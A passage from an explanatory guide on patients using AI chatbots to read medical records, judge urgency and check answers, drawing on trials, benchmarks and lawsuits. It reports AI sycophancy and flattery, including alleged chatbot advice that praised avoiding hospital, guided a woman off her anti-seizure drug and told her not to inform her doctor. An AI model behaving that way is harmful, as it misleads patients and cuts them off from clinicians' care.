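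OpenAI promises not to use connected medical records, or conversations that draw on them, to train its main models or target advertisements. For other conversations, the user's training setting applies. Someone who pastes in a lab report without using connected data should check that setting, because it determines whether OpenAI may use the conversation for training. If the user disconnects a source, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but details that appeared in a conversation remain until the user deletes that conversation.

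A company may still keep conversations that a user has deleted. In 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that many users had deleted, because The New York Times wanted them as possible evidence in a copyright lawsuit. The order lasted several months.

Patients can reduce the risk by removing details that do not affect the medical answer:

- Remove the name, address, phone number, email address, record number, insurance number and any barcode, along with the names of the hospital and its staff.
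- Replace the date of birth with an age, and exact dates with intervals such as "eight months later".
- Keep age, sex, symptoms, conditions, pregnancy, medicines with doses, and the reason for the test.
- Keep every result with its unit, the laboratory's range and any earlier values.

Cropping the name out of a photograph is safer than covering it with a highlighter, which may leave it readable. Removing identifying details limits what a stranger could learn from a leaked conversation, but it doesn't make a patient anonymous to the AI company, which usually knows the account holder's email address. A rare disease can also identify someone by itself. For especially sensitive matters, such as an abortion, a psychiatric admission or an immigration problem, some patients may prefer a small model that runs on their own computer. This keeps the text on their machine, though the answers will usually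 be weaker.

### Asking for an explanation

Suppose a woman of 60 opens her portal and finds this invented report:

| Test | New result | Eight months earlier | Laboratory's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine (mg/dL) | 1.20, high | 0.90 | 0.50–1.10 |
| eGFR (mL/min/1.73 m²) | 52, low | 73 | above 60 |
| Potassium (mmol/L) | 4.9 | 4.4 | 3.5–5.1 |

A natural question would be, "My eGFR is 52. Do I have kidney disease?" It leaves out her age, the earlier result and her medicines. A careful chatbot may ask for them, but it may also tell her that 52 falls within the range for stage 3 kidney disease, which is true and could frighten her without helping. A better question would be:

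> I am a 60-year-old woman with high blood pressure. I take lisinopril 20 mg a day and, for the past two months, ibuprofen 400 mg three times a day for knee pain. I feel well. Here are my new results, the results from eight months ago and the laboratory's ranges. What does each test measure, and is the change bigger than normal variation? What could explain it, including temporary causes? What information is missing, and what should I ask my doctor?

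A good answer would start by explaining what the tests measure. Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood. The laboratory uses creatinine, age and sex to estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood, which is called the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR). Both warning flags on the report therefore come from one abnormal measurement, her creatinine. Her potassium is normal.

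It would then explain how seriously to take a flagged result. Laboratories usually set a range to include 95 percent of healthy people, so about one in 20 falls outside it on any given test. With 20 unrelated tests, a healthy person has about a 64 percent chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). But this woman's eGFR has fallen by 29 percent, and under international kidney guidelines, a fall of more than 20 percent exceeds normal variation and should be investigated.

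The answer also has to make clear that one report cannot establish chronic kidney disease, which doctors diagnose only when the problem has lasted at least three months. A single low result might be due to dehydration or a drug. In this case, ibuprofen is an obvious possible cause. It can narrow the vessels that bring blood into the kidney's filters, while lisinopril widens the ones that carry it out, so the two together can lower the pressure that drives filtration. The chatbot couldn't have made that connection from the short question.

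Finally, the answer should include which tests would help settle the question and what to do in the meantime. Here, a repeat blood test and a urine test for protein would help. She should promptly ask her doctor or pharmacist whether to stop the ibuprofen, and she should not stop the lisinopril on her own. (The next section covers how to judge urgency, and a later one covers how to check an answer for errors.) She can now ask her doctor, "Could the ibuprofen have caused this, and when can we repeat the test?" Most doctors would readily agree to repeat the test, so a good explanation may be all she needs to get the right care.

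### What trials show about understanding

In a 2025 study, Philipp Prucker and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich gave 200 people having CT scans for cancer either the ordinary report on their own scan or a version simplified by an LLM. The simplified reports took about two minutes to read instead of seven, and 80 percent of the patients who received them found them easy to understand, compared with 9 percent of those who received the original. Doctors who checked the simplified reports found factual errors in 6 percent and omissions in 7 percent.

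This is good evidence that AI can make a difficult text readable, but a patient's rating doesn't show whether they understood it correctly. The evidence is weaker for laboratory results, because most studies have asked experts to grade the chatbot's answers without testing what patients learned from them.

A conversation might teach patients more than a simplified text, because a chatbot can ask questions and correct misunderstandings. Jang, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health*, built a small model to do this. They first trained it on artificial conversations about 8,000 invented hospital discharge notes. Then they had it teach a simulated patient, played by another AI model, and rewarded it according to how well the simulated patient did on a quiz. During this second stage, the chatbot's answers became shorter and easier to read.

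They then tested it with 13 students playing patients. Each student was assigned a real patient's discharge note but could not see it, and had 15 minutes to learn what it said by typing to a fellow student, an expert or the chatbot. On a quiz afterwards, those taught by the chatbot averaged 72 percent, compared with 65 percent for those taught by a fellow student and 75 percent for those taught by the expert.

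With only four or five people in each group, the study is too small to support Jang and colleagues' conclusion that the chatbot teaches better than non-experts. Each quiz had five to ten questions, so the chatbot's lead over the student teachers was about half a question per person. The students also scored near the top of a health literacy test beforehand, and nobody in the study was ill, tired or frightened about their own diagnosis. The experiment shows that the method can work with people, but it doesn't establish whether it works for patients who struggle with medical text.

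AI may also do no better than good written material. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, randomized parents who were hesitant about the HPV vaccine to a short chatbot conversation, official public health material or no message. The chatbot made parents more willing to vaccinate their children than no message did, but it did no better than the official material. The trial measured intentions rather than understanding, and good leaflets on HPV vaccination already exist. AI probably has more to add when the question is about one patient's record, such as a woman's creatinine and her ibuprofen, because no leaflet covers her particular case.

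#### A doctor's avatar before the first visit

In a much larger study, ChristianaCare (2026), a health system in Delaware, gave cancer patients AI video avatars of its radiotherapy doctors, with cloned voices, to watch at home before their first visit. The ASCO Post's *AI Avatar–Based Education Leads to Improved Patient Understanding of Radiation Treatment Plans* reports that 958 patients watched an avatar and 506 watched a standard educational video. Both groups then took a quiz and a satisfaction survey. The avatar group reportedly understood their treatment better, felt less stressed and were more involved in decisions. ChristianaCare presented the study at the 2026 congress of the European Society for Radiotherapy and Oncology (ESTRO).

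Neither account mentions random assignment, and an earlier report from the same clinic suggests there was none. In that report, *A Pilot Study Incorporating AI-Based Avatar Digital Engagements for Patients*, Shukla, Eduljee and colleagues gave the standard video to 267 consecutive patients and then the avatar to the next 23. Average satisfaction was nearly the same, at 4.32 and 4.33 out of 5. If the larger study assigned patients in the same way, other changes in the clinic over time could have contributed to the difference it found.

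The standard videos may also have been easy to improve on. In Applied Radiation Oncology's *Empowering the Cancer Patient Journey with AI-Driven Education* (2026), Adam Raben, who led the study, said that the older videos from professional societies were often a decade out of date or described treatments the hospital did not offer. A new video with a human presenter might have done just as well. The AI provided the doctor's face and voice, but the avatar followed a script and could not answer questions. Public accounts of the study give no quiz or stress scores, so readers cannot tell how large the benefits were.

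Raben said that his time in the exam room had fallen by as much as half because patients arrived better prepared. This helps a busy clinic, but it helps patients only if the doctor uses the remaining time for their questions. The study did not report whether patients' treatment decisions changed.

#### Learning how to use a chatbot

The largest randomized trial, reported in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested whether people get more out of a chatbot after learning how to use one. The team developed P&P Care, a Chinese chatbot that asks about symptoms and history, then suggests possible diagnoses and tests. They designed it with patients and health workers, some of whom did not know how to start a conversation with a chatbot. A blog post about the project, *Building a primary care chatbot with people, not for them*, describes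 an older woman who worried less about the AI being wrong than about saying the wrong thing herself.

The researchers made videos of 30 seconds or less on how to start and end a conversation, manage time, and steer the discussion towards what matters to the patient. They randomized people in 11 provinces to use the chatbot with or without these lessons, and analyzed 2,113 of them. Assessors who did not know which group a person was in read the conversations and scored awareness of health needs on a five-point scale. The average was 2.95 with the lessons and 2.34 without, a difference of about half a standard deviation.

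The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show that P&P Care itself improved anyone's understanding. Li and colleagues compared its conversations with 110 recorded clinic visits, and the chatbot scored higher, but the patients were different and assessors could easily tell the two kinds of conversation apart. Assessors also based the main score on the conversation itself, and people who had taken the lessons had longer conversations, which gave assessors more evidence of awareness. Nobody tested what participants remembered a week later.

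Participants rated their own awareness almost the same with the lessons (3.79) as without them (3.72). Both groups rated themselves higher than the assessors did, though the lessons narrowed the gap. Someone who feels well informed after talking to a chatbot may therefore have missed a lot. The lessons helped people aged 40 and over more than younger people. They helped rural residents less than city residents, although rural China has the greater shortage of doctors.

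The blog post calls a "shift in power and capability" the project's most profound outcome. The trial did not measure power, what doctors did afterwards, or whether participants' health improved.

### Keeping a usable summary

Patients can easily lose an explanation in a long chat history, so those with a chronic illness should also keep a short summary. OpenAI's January report on health care describes Rich Kaplan, a Seattle man with a rare clotting disease, who used ChatGPT to summarize visit notes and track his lab results. OpenAI chose this example to promote its product, but the task suits an LLM well because the facts are already in the documents and the patient can check them.

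The summary usually needs only one page. It should list current conditions, medicines with doses, allergies, major operations and the few most important results, with dates. The patient can ask the chatbot to name the source document for each entry and to write "not found" where the record has no answer, which makes invented entries easier to spot. The patient can add back their date of birth and other identifying details at the end, outside the chatbot. A copy saved as an ordinary file will still be available if the patient changes chatbots or deletes the account.

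Making a summary also tends to expose mistakes in the record. Sigall Bell and colleagues surveyed nearly 23,000 American patients who had read their doctors' notes, and reported in 2020 that 21 percent had found what they thought was a mistake. About two in five of those patients considered it serious. A chatbot can compare documents and point out that one letter lists a penicillin allergy and another does not, though the patient may be the only one who knows which is right. Under HIPAA, patients can ask in writing for a correction, and the provider normally has 60 days to act. If the provider refuses, the patient can have a statement of disagreement added to the record, where later doctors and insurers can read it.

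## Using AI to decide whether and how soon to seek care

Unlike the woman with the abnormal kidney test, who had time to read about it, someone with a new pain at midnight has to decide sooner, usually without any test results. Clinicians use "triage" to mean judging how urgent a problem is, and "disposition" to mean the resulting course of action, from self-care to an ambulance. Undertriage is recommending too little urgency, and overtriage is recommending too much.

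People can decide to stay home without anyone's permission, so a chatbot's advice can help or harm them directly. Interviews in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* suggest that people mostly ask AI about symptoms that are worrying but not clearly serious, often at night, when alone or when a clinic is hard to reach. In *Generative AI use before medical visits*, a survey of social media users in Poland, 28 percent of the 519 people who had consulted AI before seeing a doctor said they had skipped a visit because AI suggested they didn't need one. The survey can't show how many of them were right to stay home.

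### The Oxford experiment

The best-known test of whether chatbots help with this decision is a University of Oxford study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine themselves in one or two of ten medical scenarios. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the agreed answers, listed the conditions each scenario might involve.

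The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, without knowing which. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service (NHS) website. Participants then chose a disposition and named the conditions behind their choice. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models to see how well they did on their own.

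| Result | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right disposition | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right disposition | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

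On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases when given the whole scenario, but in only about two-thirds of conversations with people. In about half of those conversations, the participant's answer then left out the relevant condition. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 39 percent were correct, so they did little better than picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions.

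The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they chose whether and how soon to seek care. Overall, participants chose correctly 43 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing and 56.3 percent for the models alone. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

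In the study described in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, chatbot users decided where to seek care about as well as the control group. The chatbots therefore didn't help with that decision, but the experiment doesn't show that they made it worse. More worryingly, the control group was more likely to think of the serious conditions on the doctors' lists. Rebecca Payne, the GP who led the medical side of the study, warned that asking an LLM about symptoms "can be dangerous", but the results support a narrower conclusion.

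### What went wrong in the conversations

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. Participants had the full description in front of them, so their difficulty was knowing which details mattered. One person given the gallstones scenario never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

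In the most alarming example, two people given the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, but there was some reason for the answers to differ, because only the second person had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a classic sign of such a bleed. The advice to lie down was still badly wrong, because a severe headache with a stiff neck can also mean meningitis, another emergency.

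Missing information did not explain some of the mistakes. One chatbot gave a British participant part of an American phone number along with the Australian emergency number. Another focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little relevance to the problem. Participants also steered the chatbots with narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", and one trusted an answer because "the AI seemed pretty confident". But participants sometimes corrected a chatbot's mistakes. In a kidney stone scenario, Llama 3 initially misread the symptoms, but the participant corrected it and reached the right conclusion.

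The study has two large limitations. All three models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, and the participants were paid £2.25 to act as patients. They felt no pain or fear, and they couldn't answer questions that the scenario didn't cover, whereas a real patient can take their own temperature or notice that the pain has moved. Newer models may ask better questions and so lose less information at the start, but it is less clear that they would stop people from overlooking a correct suggestion.

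### Newer models and real symptoms

A larger experiment at Google involved people with symptoms of their own. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) offered an AI symptom checker to American users of the Fitbit health app between June 2025 and April 2026, and 13,917 people completed at least one conversation. The app randomly gave each person one of five versions, all running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The basic version worked like an ordinary chatbot and left users to decide what to mention. The other four interviewed users, two covering the standard questions that doctors learn in training and two using questions the model generated.

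The researchers checked whether the diagnosis that participants reported getting from a clinician was among the AI's top five suggestions. The interviewing versions were 27.6 percent more accurate than the basic one on average, and each of the four beat it. The standard questions led to the right diagnosis 77.5 percent of the time and the model's own questions 72.1 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. Because every version used the same model, the improvement came from how it questioned people. (Some clinics have AI interview patients before a visit, which the section on preparing for appointments covers.)

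This suggests that a patient can recover much of the information that was lost in the Oxford study by getting the chatbot to ask for it. The study measured diagnosis, though, not whether people knew how soon to seek care. It had no group without AI. Only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis, so it provides little evidence about people who never saw a clinician.

There is little evidence on what people do after consulting AI. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found only four eligible studies, all of tools that followed fixed rules. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a broader review, notes that research on deciding whether to follow a chatbot's advice relies largely on what people say they intend to do. One encouraging study, summarized by Cheng (2026) for the medical news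 site 2 Minute Medicine, linked an AI symptom checker to better choices about when to use care.

### Did ChatGPT Health miss half of emergencies?

Most tests of newer models use written cases, called vignettes, instead of people. In the most widely reported one, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health soon after its launch in January 2026. They wrote 60 vignettes and varied details such as the patient's race and whether a relative had played down the symptoms, which produced 960 responses. ChatGPT Health had to recommend monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department.

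It recommended care that was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, or 52 percent. For problems that people could have managed at home, it recommended more urgent care than they needed in 65 percent of responses, mostly a scheduled appointment and never the emergency department.

The 52 percent figure comes from only four vignettes, covering two conditions, each with and without test results. One is diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of someone short of insulin. The other, an asthma attack, accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In the asthma vignette with test results, a man had used his rescue inhaler four times without relief. ChatGPT Health noted that rising carbon dioxide in his blood was an early sign of poor breathing, but usually still advised waiting for an appointment, partly because he was "still speaking in full sentences". In a separate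 check of 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the main artery, none recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, objected that the test made ChatGPT Health choose a letter from A to D and forbade it to ask questions. They gave the same 60 vignettes to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On the four emergency vignettes, the undertriage rate depended heavily on the format:

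| How the model received the case and answered | Undertriage |
|---|---|
| Original wording and instructions, answer as a letter | 17% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words, answer in ordinary prose | 50% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words, answer as a letter | 21% |

The prose answers scored poorly partly because they were conditional plans. When the ketoacidosis case had no test results, the models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones immediately, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The scoring counted this as an appointment within 24 to 48 hours. A doctor who reviewed 23 prose answers from across the test considered 20 safe.

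The test does not show that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies, and OpenAI has changed the product since then. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, and their results do not resolve the asthma problem. When the asthma vignette contained only symptoms, the six models recommended the emergency department in only four of 12 responses, even with the original wording. The reviewing doctor doubted that this case needed the emergency department. Patients can't settle that disagreement during an attack, so if their inhaler isn't working, it is safer to treat the attack as an emergency.

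### Too much urgency and too little

Two other benchmarks give a wider view of newer models, although neither uses real patients. In August, *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on cases reconstructed from medical conversations and health questions. The models received the facts of each case in up to three stages, and at each stage the right response was either to ask for more information or to recommend self-care, a nonurgent visit or urgent care.

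When a case lacked important facts, the models asked for them first only 19 percent of the time. A short instruction to be brief, safe and focused on what to do raised that to 33.5 percent. It also raised the overall scores of 10 of the 11 models, but they still tended to recommend an appointment before they had enough information.

Hua and colleagues show how confusing this can be with ChatGPT's reply to "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" It first advised sitting down and sipping water, then gave a long list of reasons to call 911 and some common causes, and asked questions only at the end. The benchmark classes this answer as muddled. That is a little harsh, because the warnings and questions were sensible, but a dizzy person might not read as far as the questions.

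*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, April 2026) tested chatbots on psychiatric cases that an AI had written and a psychiatrist had checked. The chatbots rated emergencies as less urgent than they were in 23 of 415 responses, or 5.5 percent. Of all their mistakes, 97 percent were rating a case as more urgent than it was. These results probably overstate how well chatbots do in real use, since the messages had a median length of 564 words and included every relevant fact, which few people in a crisis would manage. Some of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells a health chatbot. The chatbots rated their confidence as high in all 23 missed emergencies, so asking a chatbot whether it is sure offers patients little protection.

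Both benchmarks showed a trade-off between the two kinds of mistake. With the short instruction, GPT-5.5 missed 10 percent of the urgent cases in CARE-Bench, but it recommended professional care in 57 percent of the cases that did not yet need it. Gemini Pro recommended care too early in only 15 percent of those cases but missed 37 percent of the urgent cases.

Some overtriage is reasonable, because the two mistakes have very different costs. Suppose p is the chance that a problem is an emergency, V is the cost of an unnecessary visit and M is the harm from staying home with a real emergency. Going is worthwhile when

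p > V / (V + M)

If M is 99 times V, a patient should go whenever the chance of an emergency is above 1 percent, and most such visits will be unnecessary. V varies a lot between people. An uninsured American may face a bill of thousands of dollars, while a British patient pays nothing but may wait for hours. A chatbot can suggest a cheaper or quicker option, such as an urgent care clinic or a nurse's phone line, but only if the patient tells it that the bill or the wait is a problem.

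### When to call for help without asking a chatbot

Some symptoms need help faster than anyone can describe them to a chatbot. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the hospital's announcement of the ChatGPT Health test, advises people to seek care directly for chest pain, shortness of breath, severe allergic reactions and changes in mental status. Adding other widely taught danger signs gives this list of reasons to call emergency services (911 in the US, 999 in the UK, 112 across the EU):

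- Chest pain or pressure.
- Serious trouble breathing, including an asthma attack that a rescue inhaler does not relieve.
- A drooping face, weakness or numbness on one side, or sudden trouble speaking, seeing or walking.
- A sudden, extremely severe headache, or a severe headache with a stiff neck.
- New confusion, a seizure, or a person who has passed out or is hard to wake.
- Swelling of the face or throat, or trouble breathing, after a food, a sting or a medicine.
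- Heavy bleeding that does not stop under firm pressure.

People who are thinking about suicide can call or text 988 in the US, or go to an emergency department anywhere. They should not wait for a chatbot to suggest it. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health 16 variations of a case in which a man had thought about taking a lot of pills, and it showed its crisis line every time. When they added normal blood test results, which have no bearing on the danger, it never showed the line.

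Someone who is seriously worried about a symptom that isn't on the list can phone a nurse or doctor, through NHS 111 in England or the nurse lines that many American insurers and clinics run.

### What to tell the AI, and what it should ask

For a problem that can wait a few minutes, the first message should cover what a clinician would want to know. The standard questions in Google's study are a good basis:

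- Where the problem is and what it feels like.
- When it started, and whether it came on suddenly or gradually.
- How bad it is, and whether it is constant or comes and goes.
- What makes it better or worse, including anything the person has already tried.
- Age, sex, pregnancy, existing conditions and medicines.
- Any other symptoms, even if they seem unrelated.

Measurements such as temperature, pulse or blood sugar are worth including when describing symptoms to an AI. In the ChatGPT Health test, overtriage of minor problems fell from 95 percent to 34 percent when the description included test results or examination findings. Including them made no clear difference to undertriage in emergencies, so a normal reading is not a reason to ignore a frightening symptom.

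Patients should leave out their own theories and other people's reassurance. When a vignette in that test mentioned friends or family thought the problem was minor, ChatGPT Health changed its recommendation in 13 percent of borderline cases, compared with 3 percent otherwise. Most of the changes stayed within what the doctors considered acceptable, but a relative's guess still shouldn't influence the answer.

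The patient should end the message by telling the AI to ask questions before it gives advice. Good questions cover danger signs that the patient might not connect with the problem, such as fever, fainting, weakness, a recent injury or operation, or use of blood thinners. They also cover whether the problem is getting worse and whether the patient can drink, walk and think normally. If the AI gives advice without asking anything, the patient can reply, "What else would you need to know to be sure this can wait?"

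The patient should then ask for a single recommendation that includes a time frame. It may help to tell the AI to judge how soon the patient needs care separately from how serious the condition might be. Fraile Navarro and colleagues included this in a longer instruction that produced their highest accuracy, 90 percent with GPT-5.3 Instant, but they ran that test only once.

If the recommendation depends on a measurement, the patient should take it immediately, or follow the more urgent advice if they can't. If the AI recommends waiting, the patient should find out which changes would mean going sooner and when to reconsider even if nothing changes. An AI's advice to seek care sooner is usually worth following. Its reassurance deserves less weight when the patient still feels that something is seriously wrong. (The next section covers how to check an answer, and the lawsuits over harmful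 advice.)

Nobody has tested this whole procedure on patients. The evidence is strongest for getting the AI to ask questions, because it comes from a randomized experiment with real symptoms.

### An example

Suppose a 48-year-old woman has had upper belly pain since dinner, and it is now nearly midnight. She might type, "I've had bad stomach pain since dinner. Could it be stress?" Her question leaves out nearly all the important details and suggests stress as the answer. A chatbot could plausibly reply that stress and indigestion are common causes, and recommend an antacid and a doctor's appointment if the pain continues, in which case she would probably go to bed.

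A better message would be:

> I'm a 48-year-old woman. For four hours I've had a steady pain under my right ribs that spreads to my right shoulder blade. It came on quickly after dinner and is 8 out of 10. An antacid didn't help. I had two similar attacks this month, but both stopped within an hour. I've vomited twice. I have no chest pain or trouble breathing, no other conditions, and I take no medicines. Before you advise me, ask whatever else you need to judge how soon I should be seen. Then give me one recommendation and tell me how soon to act on it.

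A good reply would ask whether she has a fever or shivering, yellow skin or eyes, or dark urine, and whether she could be pregnant. She takes her temperature, and it is 38.5°C (101.3°F). Repeated attacks of pain under the right ribs after meals suggest gallstones, and steady pain with a fever suggests that her gallbladder is inflamed or infected. The AI should now tell her to go to an emergency department tonight. If the pain had faded within an hour and she had no fever, an appointment in the next few days would probably have been enough.

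She can show the same message to the triage nurse at the hospital, who will need most of the same facts.

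## Checking an AI answer before acting on it

The woman with belly pain had to decide that night, but patients who plan to take an AI answer to a doctor or use it in an appeal usually have days to check it. Checking protects their credibility as well as their health, because a doctor who looks up the first study on a patient's list and finds that it doesn't exist has little reason to read the rest.

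### Errors that can sink a good case

Chatbots sometimes invent sources. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026) describes a test in which Linardon and colleagues had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental health. Of its 176 citations, 35 were invented, 64 referred to real publications but got details wrong, and only 77 (44 percent) were correct. Invented citations were much more common for body dysmorphic disorder than for depression, which has a far larger literature, so people with unusual illnesses have particular reason to check the sources they are given.

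Newer chatbots that search the web usually give working links, but the linked page may not support the claim. Kevin Wu and colleagues at Stanford reported in 2025 that about 30 percent of the statements GPT-4o made with web search had no support in the sources it cited.

The source can also be false. Cha describes in *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope* how researchers made up an eye condition called "bixonimania" in 2024, supposedly caused by too much screen time, and put fake studies of it online. The studies were attributed to a nonexistent university, and one included the line "this entire paper is made up". Within weeks, chatbots were suggesting bixonimania to people who described their symptoms. Anyone who opened that paper could have spotted the hoax, but asking a second chatbot might not have helped, because it could have drawn on the same studies.

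An accurate statement can still be wrong for a particular patient. In *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026), Miami physician Naheed Ali gives the example of someone who types "tired all the time, what supplements help?" They will probably get a list of iron, vitamin B12 and vitamin D, all of which can help some tired people. The list may not mention thyroid disease, sleep apnea or depression, which need a proper assessment.

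Chatbots also tend to settle on an explanation too early. In a 2026 study in JAMA Network Open, researchers at Mass General Brigham gave 29 textbook cases to 21 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok. The models got the possible diagnoses wrong about 80 percent of the time when they had little information, but did well once they had most of the facts. When someone is arguing for a treatment, the usual problem is that the study they cite tested people unlike the patient. A trial in healthy 50-year-olds is weak support for treating a 78-year-old man with kidney disease, and an insurer's reviewer may notice the mismatch before he does.

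Patients can also introduce a mistake by pasting in text that contains it. In a study published in The Lancet Digital Health in February 2026, Omar and colleagues tested whether models accepted fabricated medical claims placed in hospital discharge notes, social media posts and invented cases. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* reports that the study used 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, but *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the announcement from the lead researchers' institution, Mount Sinai, gives nine models and more than a million. Cha reports that the best model accepted just over 10 percent of the false claims and the worst accepted more than half.

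The models treated false claims as true nearly half the time when the claims were in a discharge note, compared with about 9 percent of the time when they were in a social media post. If a patient uploads a record that contains a wrong diagnosis, a chatbot will often accept the diagnosis as fact and base its argument on it.

Sycophancy is the tendency of a chatbot to agree with what its user seems to believe or want. *When Helpfulness Backfires* (2025) tested models for it with requests that made no sense. For example, the researchers told models that Tylenol had new side effects and asked for a note advising people to take acetaminophen instead, which is the same drug. Some models complied every time, even though they could match the two names when asked. In the test of ChatGPT Health described in the previous section, a relative's reassurance changed some of its advice.

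Of these errors, sycophancy is the hardest for patients to notice, because the answer is the one they hoped for. A chatbot's tone is little help in spotting errors. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, DeepSeek and Grok 50 questions on subjects prone to misinformation, such as vaccines and cancer. They judged about half of the 250 answers problematic, but the chatbots declined to answer only twice. The questions were meant to provoke bad answers, and all five chatbots have changed since, so the error rate is a poor guide to ordinary use today.

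### Lawsuits over ChatGPT's health advice

Two lawsuits filed against OpenAI in San Francisco in 2026 describe people who trusted ChatGPT over their doctors and relatives. The accounts below are allegations, not court findings.

According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, spent several weeks in the summer of 2025 asking GPT-4o about his dizzy spells. It told him he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure. It encouraged him to stay in his recliner and suggested that his condition would not be serious until he had eight to ten more episodes. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to the hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave".

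On July 13, Winters nearly died of a pulmonary embolism, with large blood clots in both lungs. His doctors attributed the clots to lack of movement, doubted that he had dysautonomia, and thought smaller clots might have caused the earlier dizziness. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT's reminders to see a professional became rarer as the conversations went on, and that it used stored information about his faith to reassure him.

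OpenAI could dispute how much of this the chatbot caused. By Winters's own account, several doctors had dismissed his symptoms in earlier years, and an emergency crew that examined him in June judged him stable. The complaint also quotes only some of several hundred messages.

The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, sued OpenAI and its CEO, Sam Altman, in October. Wan took lamotrigine to prevent epileptic seizures. She was losing her job and worried that trouble with her memory and speech would keep her from finding another, so she asked ChatGPT how to reduce the dose, according to WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026). ChatGPT allegedly gave her a schedule for stopping in about 25 days and later sped it up. When she had seizures and other symptoms, it allegedly described them as part of recovery, and at one point it advised her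 not to tell her doctor. She died in February, and a medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

She raised concerns about the taper at least 158 times in her chat logs. ChatGPT sometimes told her to talk to her doctors and trust them, but usually did not. She was also an extremely heavy user, averaging more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026).

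The 25-day schedule may have looked reasonable to her, and it was longer than the two-week minimum that lamotrigine's American label advises for stopping. But that advice is for patients whose doctors have decided they should come off the drug. For someone who still needs it, stopping at any speed can bring seizures back.

Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that Wan's parents argue ChatGPT was in effect practicing medicine without a license. Winters makes a similar claim. In a related case, OpenAI maintains that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) describes that suit, in which the family of Samuel Nelson, a college student, alleges that ChatGPT recommended the mixture of Xanax and kratom on which he overdosed.

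### A procedure for checking

Suppose a man of 45 has had lower back pain for three weeks, and his doctor has declined to order an MRI scan. He asks a chatbot, "Why do I need an MRI for my back pain?" The question assumes that he needs one. A compliant chatbot could reply that MRI can show slipped discs, trapped nerves and tumors, which is true, and add a few citations. Before he sends this to his doctor, he could do the following:

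1. Open every source he plans to use. He can search for the title in PubMed, a free index of medical research, and read at least the summary. He should check that the study exists, supports the claim and involved people like him.
2. Ask for the strongest case against the answer: "Argue my doctor's side. Why might an MRI not help me, or even do harm? Which facts about me would change your mind?"
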